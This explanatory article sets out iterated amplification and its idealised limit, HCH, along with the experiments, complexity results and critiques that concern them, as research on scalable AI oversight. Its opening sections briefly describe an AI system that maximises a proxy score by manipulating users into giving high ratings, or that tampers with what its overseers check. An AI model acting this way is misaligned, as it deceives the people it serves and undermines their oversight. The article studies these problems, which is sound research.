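# HCH, the Idealised Form of Iterated Amplification, and Whether Its Beliefs Can Match Those of Any Computation

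## Iterated amplification and the Bayesian ideas the subject needs

Iterated amplification is a proposed method of training AI systems to answer questions that no person could answer, or even check, alone. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of an AI model, a new model learns to imitate the results, and the person then starts again with copies of the new model. The AI researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in 2016. If the cycle went on forever and training never introduced a mistake, it would approach an idealised process called HCH, and much of the theory concerns HCH rather than systems that have been built. It is still unsettled whether HCH could know as much as an AI system trained in a more ordinary way.

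### Judging work that one does not understand

To train a machine learning system, developers need a way to score what it does. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the score can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can reliably judge a city's transit system from its design, and waiting ten years to see how it performs is far too slow for training. Developers could instead score something measurable that usually accompanies success, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that is good at maximising this measure may then raise it in ways unrelated to success, for instance by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

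In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano used the example of an AI that drafts an infrastructure bill. Searching for a draft that scores well is an optimisation problem, which more computing power solves. The hard part is predicting which of two bills would serve the country better, and the system may be able to predict this better than the people scoring the drafts. The same gap can arise even with an email, since a system that has sent a hundred billion of them may predict better than the sender which kind gets a reply. The sender can wait for the reply and judge in hindsight, but a longer wait gives the system more opportunity to tamper with whatever the sender looks at.

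Developers could avoid scoring by training the system to imitate people. This is comparatively safe, but the resulting system is only about as capable as the people it imitates. Iterated amplification is an attempt to exceed that level while keeping the safety.

Iterated amplification is meant to be a competitive way to build aligned AI systems, and both terms recur throughout the literature. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system *aligned* with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns only motive, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer likes them can still be aligned. A method is *competitive* if the systems it produces are about as capable, and about as cheap to build and run, as the best that could be built by other means. Competitiveness matters because if a safe method greatly reduced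 performance, the strongest systems would be built by people willing to skip it.

### The loop

Call the person H and the current model X. One turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer, puts another subquestion to another copy, and after a fixed number of these writes an answer to the original question.
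3. Once H has done this for many questions, a learning algorithm adjusts X until X, given only the original question, produces roughly the answer that H reached with help.
4. H returns to step 1 with the improved X.

Steps 1 and 2 are the *amplification*, because H together with the copies can do more than one copy can. Step 3 is the *distillation*, which trains a single fast model to do what H and the copies do slowly together. At first X produces noise, so H ignores it and X learns to answer whatever H can answer unaided. From then on, the assisted H stays slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning to match it.

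Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the advantage can be small. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn something. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that a team could do in parallel.

The person, H, contributes value judgments as well as skill. Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. Copies of X can estimate costs and look for risks, but somebody has to decide how much a quieter street is worth against a shorter commute. No outside standard settles that, so the answer comes only from how H combines the pieces. The hope is that X learns H's judgment as well as the skill.

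### One question through two rounds

One task in the 2018 paper serves as an example. A rule sends each number from 1 to 8 to another: 1 goes to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 3, 6 and 8 form a separate loop. The task is to find where 1 ends up after four steps. Suppose H has time for only two lookups or two subquestions per question, so it cannot look up all four steps itself.

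In round one, X is useless, and H answers only two-step questions, by looking up the rule twice. Two steps from 1 is 2 (via 4), and two steps from 2 is 5 (via 7). H answers many such questions, and X learns to give two-step answers directly.

In round two, H tries the four-step question. H asks one copy of X for the number two steps on from 1, and it answers 2. H asks another copy for the number two steps on from 2, and it answers 5. So H correctly answers 5 without ever having followed the rule for more than two steps at a time. X then learns to give four-step answers directly, and in a third round H could answer eight-step questions.

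X trains only on the question and the final answer, so it may learn to solve the problem quite differently from H. This is deliberate, because dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces is often much less efficient than treating it whole, and a model that had to work piece by piece would probably not be competitive.

### From the 2018 experiments to 2026

Christiano and colleagues ran this puzzle with up to 64 numbers and up to 63 steps, along with four other toy tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. They replaced the person with a short hand-written program that did the splitting, and they ran the parts of the cycle in parallel rather than in separate rounds. The models learned all five tasks nearly as fast as models trained to copy the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. For supervision, amplification called the splitting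 program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct examples.

So the loop can be stable, which was not obvious because the model learns from a target that changes as the model does. As the paper acknowledges, the experiments did not test whether people can split up questions worth asking, because a program did the splitting. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called their exploration of such methods preliminary.

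In 2026 researchers seem to cite the method more often than they run it. Those who work on *scalable oversight*, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system, still treat it as a standard proposal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists it alongside debate, in which two models argue before a judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) cites the 2018 paper as an inspiration for how it builds up a user's preferences from many small choices.

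Many researchers now study models that delegate to copies of themselves, with the aim of improving performance. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act at every level of a tree of delegated tasks. Each copy receives a reward for completing its own task and, in some runs, a bonus that depends on the share of its subtasks that succeed. The trained models delegated up to ten levels deep and solved tasks much harder than those in training. The structure closely resembles amplification, but the training signal comes from a checker or from another model acting as judge, whereas in Christiano's scheme it comes from a person's way of combining answers. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that rewards of this kind can reflect whether a subtask succeeded without reflecting whether it was the right subtask to create.

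Others think the original programme was a mistake. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), calls it a dead end (IDA stands for "iterated distillation and amplification", another name for the method). Byrnes expects that systems built this way would never become powerful enough to matter much, either as a danger or as a remedy. The rapid progress of current models does not obviously settle the question, because much of their skill comes from rewards on tasks with checkable answers and not from imitating an assisted person.

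### Why theorists study the limit separately

If H asks two subquestions per question, the round-two model stands in for three people: H and two copies of H, each working alone. After ten rounds the model stands in for 1,023 people, and after twenty, just over a million. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues describe the end product, "if all goes well", as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of H.

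The process can fail because X is always somewhat less accurate than the assisted H it imitates, and its mistakes carry over into the answers built on them. Suppose X gets two-step questions right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer because nothing corrects it along the way. A four-step answer depends on two of those two-step answers, so it is right 98% of the time. A 128-step answer depends on 64 of them, so it is right only about 53% of the time. In the 2018 experiments the losses were mild, with accuracy at each depth only slightly below accuracy one level shallower. Other repeated schemes have done worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) deals with AI agents that repeatedly learn from versions of themselves with access to extra information. Their performance can collapse over successive cycles unless the learning method is more robust.

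Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano broadly endorsed, addresses the worry that small departures from what H wants would accumulate over a hundred rounds. Zhu answers that imitation only gets each new model started. Most of the assurance is supposed to come from oversight, in which the assisted H audits the new model's reasoning at random and penalises anything subversive. This can work only if the auditor is stronger than the model. Zhu describes amplification as two steps forward and distillation as one step back, so each new model is weaker than the team that checks it. Zhu also concedes that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a team of aligned agents remains aligned as a whole.

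Many of these difficulties come from learning algorithms and may change with each new generation of them. Even if training were perfect, the answers that X learns to imitate might be bad. Evan Hubinger treats these problems separately in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), asking whether each proposal's training objective is good and whether a model trained on it would end up pursuing that objective. HCH is iterated amplification without the training errors, so theorists can argue about it without knowing what future models will look like. Concluding that HCH is good would still leave open how closely a real model can approximate it.

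### Prior, likelihood, posterior, expectation

Asking whether HCH would know as much as some other system means comparing their beliefs, most of which are uncertain. The literature describes such beliefs with Bayesian probability, and one example is enough to explain the few terms it needs.

A lamp in a harbour is either lit or dark each evening. One hypothesis is that the keeper tosses a coin, and another is that the keeper lights the lamp exactly when high tide falls before midnight. An observer's *prior* for a hypothesis is the probability they give it before seeing any evidence. A common way to set priors by complexity is to write each hypothesis as briefly as possible in a fixed binary code and give one that takes k bits a prior of about 2^-k. If the coin hypothesis takes 2 bits and the tide hypothesis takes 5 (real descriptions would be far longer), their priors are 1/4 and 1/32. Ignoring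 all other hypotheses and rescaling these two priors to add up to 1 gives 8/9 and 1/9.

The observer now watches for four evenings, and the lamp agrees with the tide each time. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to what the observer saw. The likelihood is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 for the coin and 1 for the tide. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling again gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

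| Hypothesis | Length | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 2 bits | 8/9 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Tide | 5 bits | 1/9 | 1 | 2/3 |

An *expectation* is an average weighted by probability. Over the next six evenings, someone who predicts the lamp from the tide will be right three times on average if the keeper tosses a coin, and six times if the keeper follows the tide. The observer gives these two cases probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected number of correct predictions is 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 6 = 5.

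The prior 2^-k is the probability that k tosses of a fair coin produce a particular string of k bits. As long as no hypothesis's code is the beginning of another's, the priors sum to at most 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves the prior, but evidence can offset this. The tide hypothesis started three bits behind, at odds of 8 to 1 against. Each evening it correctly predicted with certainty an outcome to which the coin hypothesis gave probability 1/2, so it gained one bit. After four evenings it was one bit ahead, at odds of 2 to 1 in favour.

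By the same arithmetic, a hypothesis that takes a million bits to state, which is small by the standards of a trained neural network, has a prior of 2^-1,000,000. To become as probable as a very short rival, it has to make the evidence about 2^1,000,000 times more probable than the rival does, for example by correctly predicting a million events to which the rival assigns probability 1/2 each. The length k also depends on the choice of code. Between two general-purpose programming languages, it differs by at most about the length of a program that translates one into the other, so the choice matters little when there is a lot of evidence but can decide which hypothesis is favoured when there is little.

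## What HCH is

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016) defines HCH by imagining a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

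Richard Kennaway, commenting on the post, couldn't see how this would ever produce an answer. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does the simulated Hugh, and if the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine is never used. The process can end because the copies get different questions. Another commenter, Vaniver, imagines Hugh trying to prove a conjecture that would follow from three lemmas. Hugh asks the machine to prove each lemma separately, the copy working on the first asks for proofs of smaller lemmas, and eventually some copy gets a lemma it can prove directly.

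### A version that always ends

Write H(q, M) for the answer that a person H gives to question q when H can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

This equation doesn't always define a single machine. Suppose H handles some question by passing it on unchanged and repeating whatever comes back. Then any answer satisfies the equation. A commenter called cousin_it worried about a worse case, an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it repeats it. That answer would satisfy the equation even if nobody ever had a reason to give it. Christiano agreed that the definition fixes a unique HCH only if every chain of subquestions ends, and added that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out, because a training method can't be trusted to find the good one automatically.

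A budget removes the ambiguity. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by an organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, gives H 15 minutes for each task and sets a limit n on the total number of calls to H. HCH with a budget is then a recursive function:

HCH(q, n) is the answer H gives to question q with a budget of n. While answering, H may put subquestions q₁, q₂, … to HCH with budgets n₁, n₂, …, provided that these budgets add up to at most n − 1.

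H's own work uses up one call, so anyone with a budget of 1 must answer alone. Every copy has a smaller budget than whoever consulted it, so the process has to stop. If H always reacts the same way to the same situation, each question and budget has exactly one answer. A self-repeating answer can now appear only if someone first writes it without help. The original, unlimited HCH is the limit as n grows.

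### One question as a tree

The person who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget to hand over with it, and gets back whatever the copy doesn't use. Ought's example is the multiplication 351 × 5019. With a budget of 10, it might go like this:

1. The person at the top has 9 calls left to give away, and asks a copy for 300 × 5019 with a budget of 3.
2. That copy asks another copy for 3 × 5019, gets 15,057, adds two zeros and replies 1,505,700. This took two calls, so one goes back to the top, where 7 remain.
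3. The person at the top asks for 50 × 5019, again with a budget of 3. The copy asks another for 5 × 5019, gets 25,095, adds a zero and replies 250,950. Now 5 remain.
4. The person at the top needs no help with 1 × 5019, adds up the three products and answers 1,761,669.

This forms a tree with one person at the top, two below, and one more below each of those. It needed only five of the ten calls.

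The number of people in the tree grows very quickly with depth. If each person asks ten subquestions and delegation goes six levels deep, the tree holds 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people. The person at the top starts with a budget of that size and passes 111,111 to each of ten copies, each of those copies passes 11,111 to each of ten more, and so on until the million people at the bottom get 1 each. At 15 minutes per person, the whole tree takes about 278,000 hours, or about 139 years of full-time work for one person, but nobody in it reads more than ten replies.

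In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what a tree with ten levels of people could do if each person had a day and ten questions. Such a tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with the pointers described below, but said that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was less optimistic too, and pointed out that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. The definition of HCH doesn't settle what the tree could do, because that depends on how well people can divide up hard questions.

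Replies in the tree are supposed to be instant, because otherwise all the work below would have to fit into the 15 minutes of the person at the top. Ought considered stopping the clock while a real worker waits for a reply, but the worker would keep thinking. Ought preferred to have a new worker take over when the reply arrives, using the previous worker's notes.

### Replacing the perfect copies

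Nobody can make perfect copies of a person, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that developers could build by replacing the copies with something that exists.

Suppose P is a prediction algorithm, such as a neural network trained on examples. Then HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Iterated amplification aims at this version of HCH, and each round adds one more level of consultation. The commenter Rafael Harth pointed out that every level needs its own training, so developers can approach HCHᴾ but never reach it.

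In max-HCHᴬ, an optimiser A, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, searches for the output that gets the best evaluation from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ. The person judges answers instead of writing them. The output can therefore be something the person would never have thought of, such as an unusual bridge design, as long as they would rate it highly after asking about its strength and cost. A also chooses the replies to those questions to get the best evaluation.

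The market version, HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ, uses a prediction market in which people or programs bet on what a person will say after consulting the market's own forecasts. The market's forecast of what the person will say is the answer. Christiano notes that none of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, optimiser or market inside it.

HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH, which is P's direct guess at what the ideal tree of perfect copies would answer. In the multiplication example, the two can differ. Suppose P has seen 351 × 5019 worked out in a textbook, but wrongly gives 50 × 5019 as 25,095, dropping a zero. When P predicts the ideal tree's answer, it can use the textbook and give 1,761,669. HCHᴾ has to predict what a person would answer with P's help. That person adds 1,505,700, 25,095 and 5,019, doesn't notice the missing zero, and answers 1,535,814. If P is good at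 predicting people, HCHᴾ also gives 1,535,814, which is a correct prediction of the person's answer, even though P's own mistake made that answer wrong.

So HCHᴾ will generally do worse, as Christiano says, but it's much easier to implement. A developer can give a person access to the current P, record their answers and train on them. No one has any answers from the ideal HCH to train on.

The same distinction applies to the optimiser. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a version of Christiano's text on a site for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment, contrasts max-HCHᴬ with an optimiser that maximises the score HCH would assign. Christiano thought the second optimiser much more likely to choose good actions. But a developer can't train it by conventional methods, because they can't supply HCH's scores as feedback.

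### Weak and strong HCH

In the original definition, a consultation consists of one question and one answer. Researchers now call this *weak HCH*, because Christiano later described a *strong HCH* in which people can do more with their copies. Christiano's later writing generally uses plain "HCH" for the strong version, while many other people use it for the weak one.

Strong HCH allows follow-up messages. Say a copy has answered 250,950 and H has doubts. Under weak HCH, H can only ask a fresh copy, and has to write everything that copy needs to know into the new question. Under strong HCH, H also receives a pointer, which is a label for the copy's state just after it replied. H can use the pointer to ask the same copy how it got the number. That state remains available after the follow-up, so H can return to it and ask something else, as though the first follow-up had never happened. H can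 also send the pointer to another copy, who can then question the first one directly. Real workers can't return to an earlier state, so Ought instead gives a different worker the written record of the exchange.

Pointers can also stand for data. A list of a million entries is too long for anyone to read in 15 minutes, so weak HCH can't pass it to the person at the top. With pointers, H sees something like "sort the list that starts with [A] and continues with [B]". H can open A to see what it contains, or pass B to a copy unopened. A group of people can then sort the whole list, or summarise a long book, while each looks at only a few entries or sentences. Ought's taxonomy treats data pointers and follow-up messages as separate additions.

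Weak HCH can branch, because nothing in its definition limits Hugh to one question. Vaniver's example of the three lemmas branches, and so would any sensible treatment of an everyday question like whether to have laser eye surgery, where one copy could look into the risks and another into the cost. Some readers mistakenly think that weak HCH is a chain, in which each person consults a single copy, and that only strong HCH has branches. The wording encourages this, since Hugh consults "a copy of Hugh", who consults "a copy of Hugh".

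Ought does describe a chain, but under the name *iteration*. With three calls it looks like this:

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost person starts work on task x and leaves notes, the next person reads and improves them, and the last person gives the answer. Each person knows from the number how many calls remain. Both arrangements can use a lot of labour, but in theory they differ in what they can compute.

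### What the copies could compute

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how much time or memory a program needs as the question gets longer. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) and its follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), prove which of these classes several alignment proposals can reach. In the table, n is the length of the question.

| Class | Problems that a program can settle with | Arrangement that reaches it |
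|---|---|---|
| P | a number of steps that is polynomial in n, such as n² | H alone |
| PSPACE | a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | weak HCH, even as a chain |
| EXP | a number of steps that is exponential in a polynomial, such as 2 to the power n² | weak HCH with branches |
| R | any finite amount of time and memory | strong HCH |

The proofs assume that H can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. They also assume perfect training and put no limit on the model's size or running time, so the model gives exactly the answer H would give with its help. Questioning the model takes H only the time needed to write the questions and read the replies. A scheme reaches a class if, for each problem in it, H has some strategy that makes the model answer correctly. H doesn't need to be able to check the answer. The results are lower bounds, so a scheme might reach a larger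 class than Hubinger shows.

In all the strategies, people simulate a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on a tape. To reach PSPACE, H receives the machine's current state and everything on its tape, carries out one step, and passes the updated description to the next copy. When the machine stops, the last copy reports the result and each copy above repeats it. The whole tape must fit into a question that H has time to read, so the amount of memory has to be polynomial.

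A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill a tape too long for anyone to copy out, so in the EXP strategy H instead answers questions such as "what state is the machine in at step i, and which symbol is it reading?" H asks for the state and symbol at step i − 1, and for the symbols just to the left and right at that step, then applies the machine's rules. H finds the symbol j places away from the machine's current position in a similar way. The answers for step 0 are known. The numbers i and j can be enormous, but they are still short enough to write down. For example, 2⁵⁰ has only 16 digits.

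A weak HCH that formed a chain instead of a tree could solve only problems in PSPACE, as long as its questions stayed polynomial in length. A computer could work out everyone's answers with polynomial memory by recomputing each person's question from the beginning whenever it needed it. The EXP strategy gets further because it branches, so each person can ask about several parts of the previous step.

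With pointers, H can go back to passing the tape along. The message contains a pointer to the part on the left and another to the part on the right, and H opens only what the next step requires. The tape can therefore be any length, and strong HCH can solve every problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. This proof doesn't use follow-up messages. Ought similarly concludes that either recursion or iteration becomes computationally universal once pointers are available.

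By the same measure, the basic form of debate reaches PSPACE. But the table is not a ranking of practical power. For a machine that runs for only 100 steps, the EXP strategy needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ calls, or about 10³⁰, if every copy works from scratch. Saving and reusing answers would reduce this to about 10,000 different questions, but for longer problems the number of different questions also becomes unmanageable. The people in these proofs also just follow rules that somebody chose for one particular problem. The results establish that dividing work into small pieces doesn't by itself make any computable problem impossible for strong HCH. They leave open whether people would find good ways to divide questions that don't come with a program.

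### Three ways of reading HCH

People often discuss HCH for different purposes, and an objection that matters for one purpose may be irrelevant to another. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* distinguishes three readings of HCH.

Christiano introduced HCH as a definition, the best way then available to "precisely specify 'a human's enlightened judgment.'" In an earlier version, which used the phrase "considered judgment", Christiano imagined spending a few days on a question with all the usual tools, plus an oracle that immediately gives Christiano's considered judgment on any other question. No one can observe enlightened judgment, so researchers can't test the definition as they would a theory of lightning. Shimi suggests checking it against clear intuitions, such as that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change unless new information comes in.

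An argument by Joe Collman, originally about debate, casts doubt on this reading. Suppose H is altruistic and someone asks HCH a minor question. H may decide that it would do more good to reply with something far more important, such as a cure for a type of cancer. That might be an excellent reply, but it isn't an enlightened judgment about the question. So altruism, which most people would want in H, makes HCH a worse definition of enlightened judgment.

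HCH can also serve as a partial plan for building an aligned system. Shimi compares it with *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to define what people want as what they would want if they knew all the facts, had time to consider every option and could correct their own biases. That proposal gives developers a goal but no indication of how to build a system that meets it, whereas HCH at least gives them a structure to approximate. On this reading, we assume that HCH's answers are the ones we want, and ask how closely a real system can approximate it and what that would take. Shimi places Ought's experiments, in which people worked on small pieces of a larger question, under this reading. They test what a limited HCH can do, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not showing that HCH is aligned.

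Theorists can also treat HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. They replace the person with an algorithm, or with an oracle that has stated properties, and ask what the whole system can compute. Shimi jokes that this version should be called OCO, for "Oracles Consulting OCO". Hubinger's proofs take this approach. They reveal little about enlightened judgment, because a reliable clerk could fill the person's role as well as a wise person could.

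The question of whether HCH can know as much as another system doesn't fit neatly into one of these. It matters because of competitiveness, which is a concern about building things, but much of the argument treats HCH as a computation. Abram Demski's work also mixes the two. Demski models HCH as a *bounded reflective oracle*, a formal device that can answer questions about what machines with access to it would do, and compares it with *logical induction*, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved. Logical induction comes with guarantees of rationality that Demski sees no reason to expect HCH to satisfy by default. One of these guarantees concerns beliefs that would lead their holder to accept a set of bets certain to lose money. Demski suggests that HCH might gain similar guarantees if one could assume that people, given enough deliberation,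 eventually notice and correct such inconsistencies in HCH's answers.

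## Whether dividing a question among people gives accurate answers

Few important questions can be answered by a known program, so the people in an HCH tree usually have to work out for themselves how to divide a question. The argument that their answers will still be accurate starts from how one person thinks. A scientist who spends a year on a problem has many short thoughts about small parts of it, and uses memory and notes to carry results from one thought to the next. In HCH, different copies of a person have these thoughts and pass the results to each other in messages. If the messages preserve the important information, the tree should do about as well as the scientist, and a larger tree should do better.

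The argument needs four premises:

1. People can divide hard questions into parts that someone can answer in a short time.
2. They can put the answers back together without losing anything important.
3. Mistakes don't multiply faster than checks remove them.
4. Above some level of ability, a large enough group of copies can reach any conclusion that reasoning can reach.

The premises may hold for some questions and fail for others. Even that would be a serious problem for HCH, because a hard question generates many subquestions, and a single one that nobody can divide may make the final answer wrong.

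### Dividing a hard question into short tasks

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how a tree of beginners could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes in every direction, without writing out the full table of these changes. The table would have a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers.

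Yudkowsky imagines copies who know only arithmetic and have one day each, which is enough time to learn algebra but not calculus. A metaphor can sometimes stand in for the mathematics, as acceleration does for second derivatives. But Yudkowsky knows of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, and he thinks such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. The copies could still operate a Turing machine that runs a far more intelligent program, but somebody would have to supply the program, and the copies' own judgment would play no part in the answer.

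In replies included in the same post, Christiano proposed settling the matter with experiments on simple tasks where the two of them expected different results. In the comments, a defender of the approach thought that people with moderate training could probably learn to break up such tasks, and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, another commenter pointed out that none had appeared. The defender was happy with progress on some easier physics questions but admitted that it had been much slower than hoped. Current AI models can explain Hessian-free optimisation and write code for it, but they learned about it from people who already understood calculus, so they don't provide the missing demonstration.

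How long each person has may matter more than how many people there are. One sceptic in the discussion thought that working out how to upload a human brain would take at least a year of a competent scientist's general reasoning, however people divided it. The defender asked whether 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, would do worse than one scientist with a year. They would have about 1,900 times as much working time, and the sceptic conceded that they would probably manage. But the sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although they would have about 42,000 times as many working hours. Someone with a week can spend a day or two learning what others have found and then add to it, but ten minutes is too short even to catch up.

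The defender replied that nobody has to catch up, because pointers let people work with a theory that no single person holds in mind. Suppose a theory describes reality as the only thing that satisfies two complicated constraints. One person can work on the first constraint, another on the second, and a third can reason about how they fit together without opening the pointer to either. The defender claimed that this works for anything people can formalise, since intuition is just a faster way to reach conclusions that formal steps would also reach.

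Another commenter objected that lines of work often inform one another, so each person would need to know what is happening elsewhere in the tree. The defender answered that someone who needs the results of another branch can have copies redo all of that branch's work. This would be extremely wasteful, but nobody has to run the whole tree, because iterated amplification replaces most of it with a trained model.

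The reply is weaker for skills that people can't put into words. A fluent interpreter understands a whole sentence at once because of years of practice, and may be unable to use that skill when the sentence is split among different people. The defender accepted that a tree can recover such a skill only by learning it again from evidence. HCH's accuracy on questions that need these skills then depends on whether it has a good enough way to learn from data.

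Ought tested a simple way of dividing problems among people in the autumn of 2018. It recruited 103 volunteer programmers to work in relay on mathematical programming puzzles, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer worked for ten minutes in a shared document and code editor, then passed both on to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. Ought calls this iteration, in which people form a chain rather than a tree.

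The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle went through 41 people, and a one-line bug still remained at the end, probably because ten minutes was too short for a player to understand the code and find the bug. At least one player sometimes spent the full ten minutes reading the notes.

These numbers are weaker evidence against HCH than they seem. Forty-eight hours spread over 40 puzzles averages 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, and one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. Many of the chains therefore stopped before they had used much more time than a single person might need. The volunteers had also had little chance to develop good habits for handing over work, and Ought didn't run a careful comparison with people working alone. Still, it seems that catching up can use most of a ten-minute turn, as the sceptic expected.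 A tree would save some of this time, because each person would see only a subquestion and not everyone's notes, but somebody would have to write subquestions that make sense on their own.

### Putting the answers back together

Many people who have worked on large projects doubt that dividing a question among people gives accurate answers in general. For example, ten engineers designing an instrument that contains a laser spend much of their time explaining things to one another, because the best way to fix a problem with the laser may be to change an algorithm, or to find out that customers never needed the feature that caused it. If a hundred engineers each had a tenth of the time, none of them would know enough about the other parts to notice such solutions. Similarly, a business owner who was also an expert on contracts would probably write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer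 working together.

Defenders of HCH reply that companies have problems that HCH wouldn't. Employees compete for credit and promotion, whereas copies of one person want the same things. In economists' models of why organisations waste effort, most of the waste would disappear if people had the same interests. Copies could also perfect one way of working together and use it at every point in the tree, while a company has to train each new employee.

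The sceptics answer that people with a common goal still have to work out what each piece of work contributed. This problem, called *credit assignment*, is partly one of information. During the COVID pandemic, housemates who trusted each other completely could still find it easier to charge one another for risky outings than to negotiate over each one, because everybody could see from the price how bad a risk was for the others. In HCH, a person who reaches a wrong conclusion from ten subanswers has to find the bad one, and has no more time or context for this than anyone else.

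HCH has a practically unlimited supply of labour for such detective work. It is less clear whether the labour helps, since coordination tends to get harder as organisations grow. Comparing HCH with companies can't settle this, because no company has consisted of copies of one person who can go back and question each other's earlier states. But given the comparison, HCH's defenders have some burden to explain which difference between a company and HCH solves the coordination problem, and how.

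Ought (2020) ran a more direct test of recombination, using Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, by giving subclaims and quotations that supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence.

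The judges had not read the review, and they saw each step of an argument separately from the other steps. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments. Judges who saw a bare claim did no better than chance, so they weren't relying on what they already knew. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, which made 69% of its verdicts correct. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims gave 65%, so it isn't clear that adding subclaims helped. Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining different judges' answers after seeing the results. Other choices lowered the accuracy for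 arguments with subclaims to as little as 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim.

The mistakes are more informative than the totals. In two cases, each piece of text was accurate, but the information the judges needed was spread over the whole passage. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", and a judge who saw only these could reasonably picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which was obvious from the whole review but not from any short quotation. Another review described in detail the small humiliations of a woman called Ruth. The paragraph as a whole made the film sound good, although the reviewer didn't say so in any one sentence.

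The judges had a harder task than people in HCH because they had to decide on what they were given, whereas people in HCH could ask for more context. But their task was also easier, because experts who had read the entire review did all the dividing for them.

Recombination could also lose the person's values. Yudkowsky compares HCH to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about an English speaker who answers messages in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argues that good people who each perform one step of a large computation similarly can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

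This would undermine the transit example, in which the answer depended on how H weighed quiet streets against short commutes. Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He thinks a system goes wrong only when something in it optimises for the wrong thing, so the aim is to combine people without introducing anything that does. Whether a large tree can keep such things out is a separate and difficult question.

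### Keeping mistakes under control

Ought points out in its taxonomy that each additional call to H makes it more likely that at least one call goes wrong. A bad answer can spoil all the answers above it, unless the people who receive it are careful. In the tree of 1,111,111 people described earlier, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean about 1,100 mistakes.

Asking a question several times and comparing the answers can remove mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with language models playing the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution almost always failed with more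 than five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves and gave each move to a fresh model, which saw only what it needed for that move. For each move they collected answers until one led every other by a fixed number of votes. They also threw out answers in the wrong format, since a model that gets the format wrong has often reasoned badly too. The system made all million-odd moves without an error and needed only fairly small models.

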